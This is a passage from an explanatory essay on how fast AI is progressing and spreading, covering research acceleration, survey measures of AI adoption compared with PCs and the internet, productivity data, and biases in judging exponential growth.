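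Whether the recent speedup lasts also depends on its cause. A new training method can produce rapid gains until companies have used up the easy improvements. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the speedup came from reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers. Companies could expand this training very quickly at first because it used a small part of their computing power. Once it uses a large part, they can expand it only as fast as their total computing power grows. If reinforcement learning was the main cause, progress should slow even as AI takes over more research.

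If AI itself is the main cause, the acceleration depends on the feedback between better AI and faster research. Davidson divides this feedback into three links: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence for the first link. They are weaker evidence for the second, because a shortage of chips for experiments could still become a bottleneck. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

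Researchers could watch for such a bottleneck by recording how long experiments wait for chips and how much each experiment improves the models. They could also test Cotra's argument that the help from AI has to keep growing. If it is correct, progress should slow at a company whose researchers stop getting faster, even if AI still does most of their coding.

Any acceleration should also show up at more than one company, because combined growth can rise when a fast-growing company becomes a larger part of the total. This problem affects the figures in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, which reports that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If a company grows 3.5-fold a year and another, with a tenth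 of its revenue at the start, grows tenfold, their combined growth rises from 4.1-fold in the first year to 6.4-fold in the third, although neither has accelerated. Todd therefore asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it earns most of the revenue.

The most convincing evidence would come from work that companies cannot easily train their models for. METR's open-ended tasks are one example, especially if models begin to design tests that METR's staff want to use. Another is research in mathematics, algorithms and computer security, where METR began to examine the rate of new discoveries in August 2026. Researchers would have to account for the importance of each discovery, because AI could greatly increase the number of minor results without speeding up the major ones.

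## How quickly people and businesses have taken up AI

Surveys taken at almost the same time put American use of AI at between 12% and 78%, so any claim that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies depends on what the underlying survey counted.

### What counts as adoption

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve (Allen, 2026), compared three surveys from the end of 2025.

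| What the survey measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Workers who used it every day in the previous week | 12% |
| Share of the workforce employed by firms that use AI | 78% |

Most of the difference comes from whether one counts firms or people. Companies with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI more than small firms do. Suppose 99 firms have 10 employees each and another has 990. If only the large firm uses AI, and a fifth of its staff use it, then 1% of firms use AI, half of workers work for a firm that uses it, and 10% of workers use it themselves.

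Reported AI use also depends on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use in "any of its business functions", and the reported rate among manufacturers rose by 159% between the two versions. Combining the two series therefore produces a surge that comes mostly from the new question.

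Survey figures for AI use are higher when they count everyone who has ever used it than when they count only regular users. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026) reports that 75% of adults have used it and 30% use it daily. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts adoption at 62% in May 2026, but reports that only a quarter of users, or about 15% of adults, use it daily, half the CCIA figure.

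Another difference is that people can try a free chatbot and abandon it without paying, whereas someone who buys a computer or a subscription must expect some value from it. Two technologies with the same share of users may therefore differ in how much those users depend on them.

### AI, computers and the internet at the same age

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming designed the survey in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) to compare AI with earlier technologies. The US government's Current Population Survey first asked workers in 1984 whether they used a computer for their job. Bick, Blandin and Deming asked a large online sample of adults aged 18 to 64 almost the same question about generative AI. They counted the years of adoption for each technology from its first mass-market product: the IBM PC in August 1981 for computers, the opening to commercial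 traffic in April 1995 for the internet, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 for generative AI.

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* first estimated that 39% of working-age adults were using generative AI in late 2024. The version published in 2026 raised this estimate to 45%. It also concluded that AI had spread faster at work than the PC, whereas the earlier version said they had spread equally fast. The revision of six percentage points is more than half as large as the growth in AI use between late 2024 and late 2025.

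Later surveys allow a comparison of the technologies at closer to the same age. The AI figures in the table come from two series that the economists update quarterly, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

| Time since launch | Generative AI | Earlier technology |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 years, any use | 46% | Internet, 20% |
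| Just over 3 years, any use | 58% | Computers, 20% |
| Just over 3 years, use at work | 43% | Computers, 25% |

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* put generative AI use at 60.8% of working-age adults in its latest results, from August 2026, with 40.5% of workers using it for their job. Growth in overall use slowed from ten percentage points in the year to August 2025 to six in the following year.

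Use at work fell from 45.2% in May to 40.5% in August. The economists surveyed about 4,500 people each time, so chance would seldom move the figure by more than about three points. But they used an online panel rather than a random sample of the population, so a change in who answered could have caused the drop. The Stanford lab notes that another survey had already found a fall in use at work, while Gallup found a rise. One quarter's drop is not enough to show that workers are giving up AI.

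### Where to start the clock

Bick and his colleagues point out that three popular computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, four years before the IBM PC. Counting from 1977 would make computer adoption look slower. ChatGPT also had predecessors. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, and companies soon sold writing tools based on it.

How much faster AI spread than computers depends on which of these starting dates we use. AI had reached 40% of workers by November 2025, three years after ChatGPT and almost five and a half years after GPT-3. In the government survey, about 37% of workers used a computer in 1989 and 47% in 1993, so computers probably passed 40% in early 1991. The table shows how many times faster AI reached 40% for each pair of starting dates.

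| | AI from June 2020 | AI from November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers from 1981 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Computers from 1977 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

AI is ahead whichever dates are used, but its lead is more than twice as large with the most favourable dates as with the least favourable. The true lead over PCs may be even larger, because the government asked about computers of any kind, which would include the mainframe terminals that many office workers used in 1984. Businesses had been buying mainframes since the 1950s.

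AI's lead over the internet is less certain because it depends on the starting date chosen for AI. About 60% of Americans were online seven years after 1995. AI reached that level three and a half years after ChatGPT's release but almost six years after GPT-3's, so counting from GPT-3, it spread only slightly faster than the internet.

### Devices people already had

The first IBM PC cost $1,565 without a screen, and going online in 1995 required a computer, a modem and a subscription. When ChatGPT appeared, about 97% of working-age Americans lived in a home with internet access, and the chatbot was free.

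Comparing use at home with use at work gives a rough idea of how much low cost helped AI spread. In Bick and his colleagues' first estimates, 34% of people used AI outside work two years after ChatGPT's release, compared with 5% who used a computer at home three years after the IBM PC's. At work, where employers had paid for the computers, the figures were almost equal, at 27% for AI and 25% for computers. Low cost therefore probably explains much of AI's early lead, but not all of it, because by early 2026 AI was well ahead at work too.

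Meta's social network Threads had a similar advantage. It signed up 100 million people in five days in July 2023, mainly because anyone with an Instagram account could join in a few taps. It worked much like Twitter, which was 17 years old, so its rapid spread did not depend on a great technical advance. The number of chatbot sign-ups is also weak evidence of how fast AI is improving.

### Two centuries of shorter delays

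The time between a technology's invention and its adoption by countries was shrinking long before AI. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted these technologies 45 years after their invention.

Few countries recorded when they first used a technology, so Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated the date from how its use later grew. In their model, use grows very fast at first and then settles towards a steady rate. If growth is still slowing sharply when a country's records begin, the technology probably arrived not long before. For steam and motor ships, the method gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The method does not always work. In an earlier version of their paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) discarded about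 a third of their estimates, mostly because those estimates dated adoption to more than ten years before the technology was invented.

The delay was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it did not begin with computers or post-war globalisation. It also cannot continue in a straight line, because the delay was about 14 years for the PC and would reach zero for technologies invented around 2006.

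Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies. They estimate average delays of 51 years for the telephone, 14 for PCs, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. Their equation is

ln(delay) = 4.35 − 0.0111 · (year of invention − 1820)

The two-century trend predicts a delay of about eight years before an invention from 2022 arrives. AI arrived sooner, since people in most countries could use ChatGPT within months. A separate equation for technologies invented after 1990 predicts a delay of about a year and a half, which is closer to what happened, but it is based on only three technologies, all generations of mobile network.

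Some recent technologies have been slow to arrive. Fink and his colleagues estimate a delay of 37 years for electric cars, counting from a 1973 prototype, and 56 years for solar power, counting from the first silicon cell in 1954. The delay for AI would also be many decades if counted from the first neural networks of the 1950s.

A country can get a new technology early without using it heavily. Comin and Mestieri (2022), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies but falling further behind in how much they used them. Fink and his colleagues find that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced economies do. They see signs of catching up for mobile networks, but they measured those by coverage, which can include people who live within reach of a 4G signal but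 don't own a phone.

### Whether faster-improving products spread faster

If rapid improvement made technologies spread, AI's fast adoption would be indirect evidence that it is improving fast. Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, tested this link with 18 products in the United States, from the car to the DVD player. They compared the improvement rate of each product's main technology, such as electric motors for washing machines, with how many percentage points of its market the product gained each year.

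| Stage of adoption | Correlation between improvement and speed of adoption |
|---|---|
| From launch to 10% of the market | 0.53 |
| From 10% to 30% | 0.38 |
| From 30% to 50% | 0.34 |

Products based on faster-improving technologies spread faster, especially at first, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant between 30% and 50% adoption. The technologies kept improving at about the same rate while adoption slowed, so the slowdown probably came from a shortage of new customers.

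Woo and Magee also estimated how price affects the speed of adoption:

ln S = m + γ · k + β · C + α · N

S is the speed of adoption and k is the technology's improvement rate in per cent a year. C is 1 for household products that cost more than about $1,000 and 0 otherwise, N is 1 for products that farms or hospitals buy, and m is a constant. For adoption up to 10%, γ is 0.021 and β is −0.82. A product spreads about 24% faster if its technology improves by ten more percentage points a year. A household product that costs more than about $1,000 spreads 56% more slowly than a cheaper one. The lower price speeds up adoption about as much as 39 extra percentage points of yearly improvement, which is more than the difference between the improvement rates of electric motors and microprocessors.

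The evidence for the link is weaker than a sample of 18 products suggests. Five of them share one improvement rate because they all depend on electric motors, yet refrigerators reached 10% of homes almost four times as fast as dishwashers did. Generative AI is also far outside the range of the data. Its adoption rose about 25 percentage points a year before August 2024, compared with 3.3 for the DVD player, the fastest product in the sample up to 10% of homes.

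### Use at the end of 2026

The largest counts of AI users come from the AI companies themselves. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. We can't add these figures because many people use both products, and we can't rank them because a monthly count, unlike a weekly one, includes people who opened the app only once in four weeks.

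Workplace figures are lower. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports Census Bureau data showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing. Larger firms are also more likely to use AI. *AI adoption by firm size* (Poleg) shows that in August more than a third of the largest firms used it, compared with about a fifth of the smallest.

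According to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. Gallup's 53% is higher than the 40.5% in Bick and his colleagues' August survey, perhaps because it includes people who use AI only a few times a year and would not call themselves users.

Even people who use AI at work spend little of their time on it. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that American workers as a whole spent 5.3% of their working hours using generative AI in August 2026, or about two hours of a 40-hour week, down from 6.3% in May. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern "widespread but shallow". People in most occupations use AI for some tasks, but within most occupations fewer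 than half of workers use it at all. Workers with the same job and access to the same models differ so much in their use of AI that the models' abilities cannot be the only limit on adoption.

### Why electric motors took forty years to pay off

Widespread but shallow use has a precedent in the electrification of American factories, Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example. The economic historian Paul David described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much.

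In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long metal shaft that ran along the ceiling, and leather belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. The whole system turned even if only one machine was in use. Owners put the machines that needed the most power near the engine, even if that didn't match the order of production. They also built factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short.

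Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. By 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery. Most factory owners had steam engines and buildings that worked well, and replacing them early would have cost more than it saved. Electricity was also expensive until large regional power companies brought prices down, particularly after about 1914.

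Replacing the steam engine with an electric motor saved some energy but left the factory arranged as before. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could remove the shafts and belts, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one for repairs without stopping the rest. Ceilings no longer had to be strong enough to hold the shafts, so companies could build single-story factories with lighter materials.

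Engineers and architects had to learn to design such factories, and owners mostly adopted the designs when they needed a new building anyway, as many did during the construction boom of the 1920s. By then, motors supplied more than half of factory power. Annual growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity was about five percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the previous decade. David attributed roughly half of this increase to electrification, because productivity had risen most in the industries that added the most motor power.

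Computers later followed a similar but faster course. American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and then by almost 3% a year until 2004. The faster growth began about 14 years after the IBM PC came out, but four decades after the first business computers.

Businesses could benefit from AI sooner than they did from electric motors, because they do not need new buildings to use it. But they may need to reorganise their records, decide who is responsible for mistakes and change what their employees do. A business that gives staff a chatbot but leaves every job the same may gain little, like factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else.

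### What productivity data show so far

Most executives have not yet seen an effect from AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

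Workers report that generative AI saves them time. In Bick and his colleagues' August survey, the savings came to 2.1% of all working hours, or about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users. Their 2024 paper calculated that a saving of 1.4% could raise productivity by 1.1%. The same ratio today would give about 1.7%, or less than half a percentage point for each year since ChatGPT's release. An executive could easily miss a gain that small among the other changes in a company's results, and a worker who finishes early may take a break instead of producing more. But according to the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, some firms in its region say AI is helping them expand output with the staff they have.

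National statistics may already include some of this gain, as the St. Louis Fed argues in an analysis described in SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. American output per hour grew by about 1.4% a year from 2015 to 2019 and by about 2.2% a year from late 2022 to mid-2025. By the end of that period, it was roughly 2% higher than it would have been at the earlier rate, which is close to the share of time workers say they save. The match is weak evidence, however, because the pandemic disrupted productivity before this period and growth often changes by this much for other reasons.

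The data so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view, described earlier, that AI's effects will take decades. But the same data would also fit much faster change, because four years after Edison's power station opened, electricity had still had almost no effect on factory productivity.

If American output per hour grew by 3% a year or more from now until the early 2030s, that would count against the slow view, because AI would have had a large effect within about ten years of ChatGPT, sooner than the PC or the electric motor did. The gains would also have to be largest in the industries that use AI most, as David found for electric motors. And they would have to remain after excluding data centre construction and chip production, which can raise output before other businesses benefit from AI.

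Smaller changes could provide earlier evidence against the slow view. One would be a jump in the share of working hours spent using AI, from about 5% to perhaps 25% within two or three years. Another would be large gains at old companies that had not reorganised, because the slow view holds that gains take time because companies must reorganise first. If AI use keeps spreading but the share of working hours spent using it and the share of companies with higher profits don't change, the slow view will look stronger.

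## How far personal impressions of progress can be trusted

Most people judge the pace of AI from the models they use, the news they read and their memories of older technology. These impressions can reflect qualities that benchmarks don't measure, such as whether a chatbot's answers are pleasant to read. But they also go wrong in several ways, making progress look either slower or faster than it is.

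### Why people underestimate exponential growth

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the first few values of an exponential series and asked them to guess later ones without calculating. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), describe the results with a simple model. When a quantity really grows by a factor of e^b each year, people guess as if it grew by a factor of

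α · e^(βb)

Here β is the share of the true growth rate that people take into account, and α is their general willingness to name large numbers. A perfect guesser would have a value of 1 for both. For most people, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph.

Errors this large make forecasts far too low within a few years. The series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year and reaches 22,026 five years after the last value shown. With α at 1, someone with a β of 0.20 would guess about 400 for that year, and someone with a β of 0.04 would guess about 180.

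The same bias affects how people handle money. Someone who expects $1,000 saved at 7% to earn $70 every year will predict a total of $3,800 after 40 years, but with compound interest it grows to almost $15,000. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that more biased households borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar ones. *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2016) estimates that about a third of Americans are fully biased and reports that a simple graph did not help.

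People also misjudge growth that has already happened. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates rose in almost a straight line, were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7%. If people remember AI in the same way, they will think the models of two years ago were better than they were and underestimate the progress since.

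The wording of a question can greatly reduce people's error in estimating exponential growth. In *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021), participants guessed how many people would have a disease after 30 days if 974 had it at the start. Some saw a daily growth rate and others saw the equivalent doubling time.

| Description of the growth | Median guess | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
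| 9% a day | 5,000 | 12,923 |
| Doubles every 8 days | 15,000 | 13,105 |
| 26% a day | 15,000 | 999,253 |
| Doubles every 3 days | 256,000 | 997,376 |

People would therefore probably understand Epoch AI's estimate better as a price that halves about every three months than as a 13-fold fall each year. Falling quantities are also easier to judge than rising ones. When Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students exponentially shrinking series, the typical β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and about a quarter of the students guessed correctly. So people may judge the falling price of AI more accurately than its rising abilities.

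*Is my visualization better than yours?* reports that people underestimated future growth when a chart used an ordinary scale but overestimated it when the chart used a logarithmic one, which researchers often use to plot AI progress. In the experiment for *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer), participants also strongly overestimated the accuracy of their guesses. A calculator can correct arithmetic mistakes but not a misunderstanding of how exponential growth works.

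### What users think AI does for them

Users can also overestimate how much a tool helps them. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Most used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

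By these averages, a developer who spent two hours on a task with AI would have thought AI saved half an hour, when the task would have taken about an hour and 40 minutes without it. Perhaps AI made the work easier, and the developers mistook less effort for less time.

In August 2025 METR began a second study, with newer tools and a larger group. METR (2026) gives the results of both.

| Study | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
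|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The new estimates suggest that AI had begun to save time, although both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the study missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI.

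Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of the developer's time. If the developer keeps half of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, the study will measure a saving of only 17%.

Lower pay probably made these problems worse, since METR had cut its rate from $150 an hour to $50. Timing the work also became harder, because some developers did other work while an AI agent handled the task. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a 20% speedup. It deliberately used assumptions that favoured AI, to see how much selection might matter, and the figure was not meant as a best guess.

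The first trial is good evidence that skilled people can get even the direction of AI's effect wrong, but it does not show that they misjudge how fast AI is improving. If developers always overrate their tools by the same factor, they will still correctly judge the change from one model to the next. The error matters more for people who have just started using AI, because they will exaggerate the difference between working with it and working without it.

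### Progress that people can no longer see

Once AI does a task well enough, people may not notice further improvement. In a December 2026 study for Epoch AI, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Luke Emberson and Das found that American adults recognised 71% of images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney, but only 54% of those from models released since 2025, close to what they would get by guessing.

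If people recognise some images with certainty and guess evenly on the rest, these results mean that the share they recognise fell from 42% to 8%. Viewers' answers therefore reflect a large improvement in the images, though viewers may not have been aware of it. Their answers can hardly reflect much more improvement, because the score can't fall far below 50% however realistic the images become. Benchmarks become uninformative near their limits for the same reason.

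Other tests find that people do only slightly better than chance, although results vary with the type of picture. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues report a 62% success rate among over 12,500 players of a Microsoft quiz, who did best on portraits and worst on landscapes. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), participants identified about 56% of real pictures and 52% of artificial ones. They spent an average of seven seconds on each picture, and those who looked for longer did better. Some flaws are therefore still visible, but people who scroll past a picture are unlikely to notice them.

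Verasight's *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos* found that 71% of 1,000 American adults polled had at least some confidence that they could recognise AI videos. Video may be easier to recognise than still images, so this does not prove that they are overconfident. But if they were, everyday experience would not correct them, because people notice the clumsy fakes and take the convincing ones for real. They can therefore go on believing that AI images look clumsy even as the clumsy ones become rare.

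Progress in text models is also hard to notice when the user's questions are easy. On the simple curve for METR's time horizons with β set to 1, doubling a model's horizon from four hours to eight raises its success rate only from 98% to 99% on five-minute tasks, but from 50% to 67% on four-hour tasks. Someone who uses AI to write short emails will therefore see almost no progress, while a programmer who gives it four-hour tasks will see a lot.

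### Why GPT-5 disappointed people

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 shows that impressions of progress can differ widely from measurements. Sam Altman had compared GPT-4 to a university student and GPT-5 to an expert with a PhD. Many users expected a large improvement and were disappointed. Critics took the launch as a sign that AI progress was slowing.

The size of the gain on benchmarks depended on which older model people compared the new model with. OpenAI reported these scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix faults in real software.

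| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 30.8% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 69.1% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 74.9% |

GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4o but only slightly better than o3, which was less than four months old. METR's time horizons show a similar pattern: GPT-5's is about 54 times as long as GPT-4's but only 1.8 times as long as o3's. Even that smaller gain amounts to a doubling every 133 days, almost exactly the pace Ryan Greenblatt estimated for 2025, so GPT-5 was roughly on trend. OpenAI had already released much of the progress since GPT-4 under other names, so the release with the new version number added only the latest part.

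The launch also went badly. A chart in OpenAI's presentation had a taller bar for a score of 52.8% than for one of 69.1%. For part of the first day, the system that chose between GPT-5's fast and slow versions did not work, and Altman said this made the model seem much less capable than it was. Users who tried it that day may have judged the answers they got correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion about the model's abilities.

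Some of the disappointment was justified. People who missed GPT-4o's warmer manner had lost something that software tests do not measure. Their complaints were good evidence about the product, but weak evidence about whether AI's general abilities were improving more slowly.

### Why change can seem faster than it is

Frequent launches can make progress seem faster than it is. According to *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (Mollick, 2026), GPT-4 was the best model in the world from early 2023 to early 2024. Since then, twenty models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have held the lead, or about one every six weeks. Readers who treat every record as a breakthrough will overestimate the pace, as many people probably did in the 1990s when they spoke of "Internet time".

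Seeing growth in small, frequent steps can also make people expect less future growth. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), showed 128 students three, five or seven points from the same growth curve. Students who saw three points predicted values about three times as high as those who saw seven. They seemed to look at the differences between neighbouring points, which are smaller when there are more points. If people react to AI models in the same way, many small releases could make the present feel hectic yet lead them to underestimate future progress.

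Demonstrations exaggerate progress because companies choose what to show. If a model succeeds at a task one time in ten, a company that tries it 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success to film. Viewers may conclude that AI can do the task, years before it can do so reliably. In December 2023 Google published a video in which its Gemini model appeared to respond to live speech and hand movements. Google had given the model still images and written prompts, and shortened its answers.

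Selection affects informal tests as well. The writer Scott Alexander asked his readers to tell AI art from human art, and reports in *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* that their median score was 60%. He had left out AI pictures with obvious faults, such as misshapen hands, and he notes that this made the test unlike ordinary experience. The result is therefore better evidence of how good AI art could be at its best than of how good it usually was.

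People may compare AI with a past that they remember poorly or never experienced. In 1999, a four-year-old PC had lost about 90% of its value to newer machines, but about half of today's Americans were then under 13 or not yet born. If they expect computers and phones to last for years, a one-year-old AI model will seem to age unusually fast. Older people can make the same mistake if they remember their latest phone better than the PC they replaced in the 1990s. This error makes earlier technologies seem to have changed more slowly than they did, but does not affect how fast people think AI is improving.

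### What it means to say that AI is developing too fast

Polls suggest that many people would like AI to develop more slowly. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, published a YouGov poll of American voters in which 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

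These answers are about what people want and do not show how fast they think AI is improving. A person who says AI is moving too fast is comparing it with how fast they think governments, schools or workers can adapt. Someone who thinks AI is improving slowly could still find it too fast because laws are changing even more slowly. Someone else could think it is improving faster than any earlier technology and still want it to speed up, for instance to find new medicines.

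For the same reason, a rise in the share of people who say AI is developing "too fast" is not evidence that it is developing faster. People may have lost trust in AI companies or begun to worry about their jobs while the pace stayed the same. To learn how fast people think AI is changing, a pollster would have to ask for an estimate that can be checked, such as how much the price of a given AI task has fallen in a year. The experiments on exponential growth suggest that most people would guess too low, including many who think AI is developing too fast.

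### Repeating old prompts

People can rely less on memory by saving a set of prompts and giving them to each new model. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, has for years asked image generators for an otter using wifi on a plane. In October 2026, he said the otter test "has fallen" when he compared AI at that time with AI 30 months earlier, when he published his first book on the subject.

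He also counts 180 models that are better than GPT-4 was at its release, including 19 that can run on a modern smartphone. When he gave Claude Opus 5.5 a few sentences of instructions, it researched, designed and drew the charts for his article in minutes. It also pointed out that he had miscounted the months between his two books. In early 2024, he says, he would have had to guide a chatbot through every step. But he found that AI was still quite bad at long-form writing.

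Repeating a prompt gives a fairer comparison than memory because the old result is still available. But the otter test can't measure further progress now that models pass it. Mollick has also published the prompt many times, so it may be in the training data. His claim that the charts would have taken him hours is the same kind of estimate that the developers in METR's study got wrong.

The starting date also affects how fast progress appears, as it does in METR's own trend. Mollick's comparison starts with four-minute tasks, which he dates to 2024. GPT-4 had already reached that level in March 2023, so progress was slower than his dates suggest.

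Anyone who repeats this test should use many prompts, since the same model can give a good answer one day and a bad one the next. Suppose an old model succeeds at 60% of a user's tasks and a new one at 80%. With ten prompts, the new model has about a 22% chance of doing no better than the old one. With fifty, the chance falls to about 2%. The user should include some prompts that current models fail, to leave room for improvement, and keep all the prompts private. The user should also save the old answers, because companies withdraw most closed models within about two years.

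### Blind comparisons and written predictions

A user comparing saved answers can still be biased if they know which model wrote each one. Someone who expects the new model to be better may look harder for its strengths, and someone tired of hype may look for its faults. A friend or a short program can remove the names and shuffle the answers before the user scores them. A user who doesn't know the subject may still score a confident wrong answer above a hesitant correct one, so blind scoring works best when the user can check the facts or run the code.

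People always know whether they are using AI, but they can test whether it saves them time by copying METR's method on a small scale. They can list tasks, toss a coin to decide which ones to do with AI, and time them all. METR's second study shows that this can go wrong if they leave out tasks that would be painful without AI, or if they don't finish every task, whichever way the coin lands.

People also misremember what they used to expect, a problem that written predictions address. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Someone who wrongly remembers expecting AI to reach its current level will not notice that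 they underestimated it. Ajeya Cotra published her forecast for METR's time horizons in January 2026, so she could see within weeks that it had probably been too low.

A useful prediction needs a number, a date and a way to check it. For example, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost 0.04 cents a question in mid-2026, and someone could predict whether it will cost less than 0.01 cents by December 2027. The price will be about 0.004 cents by then if it keeps falling at the rate Epoch AI found for two-year-old achievements, but about 0.02 cents if it falls only as fast as Zhu's hedonic index.
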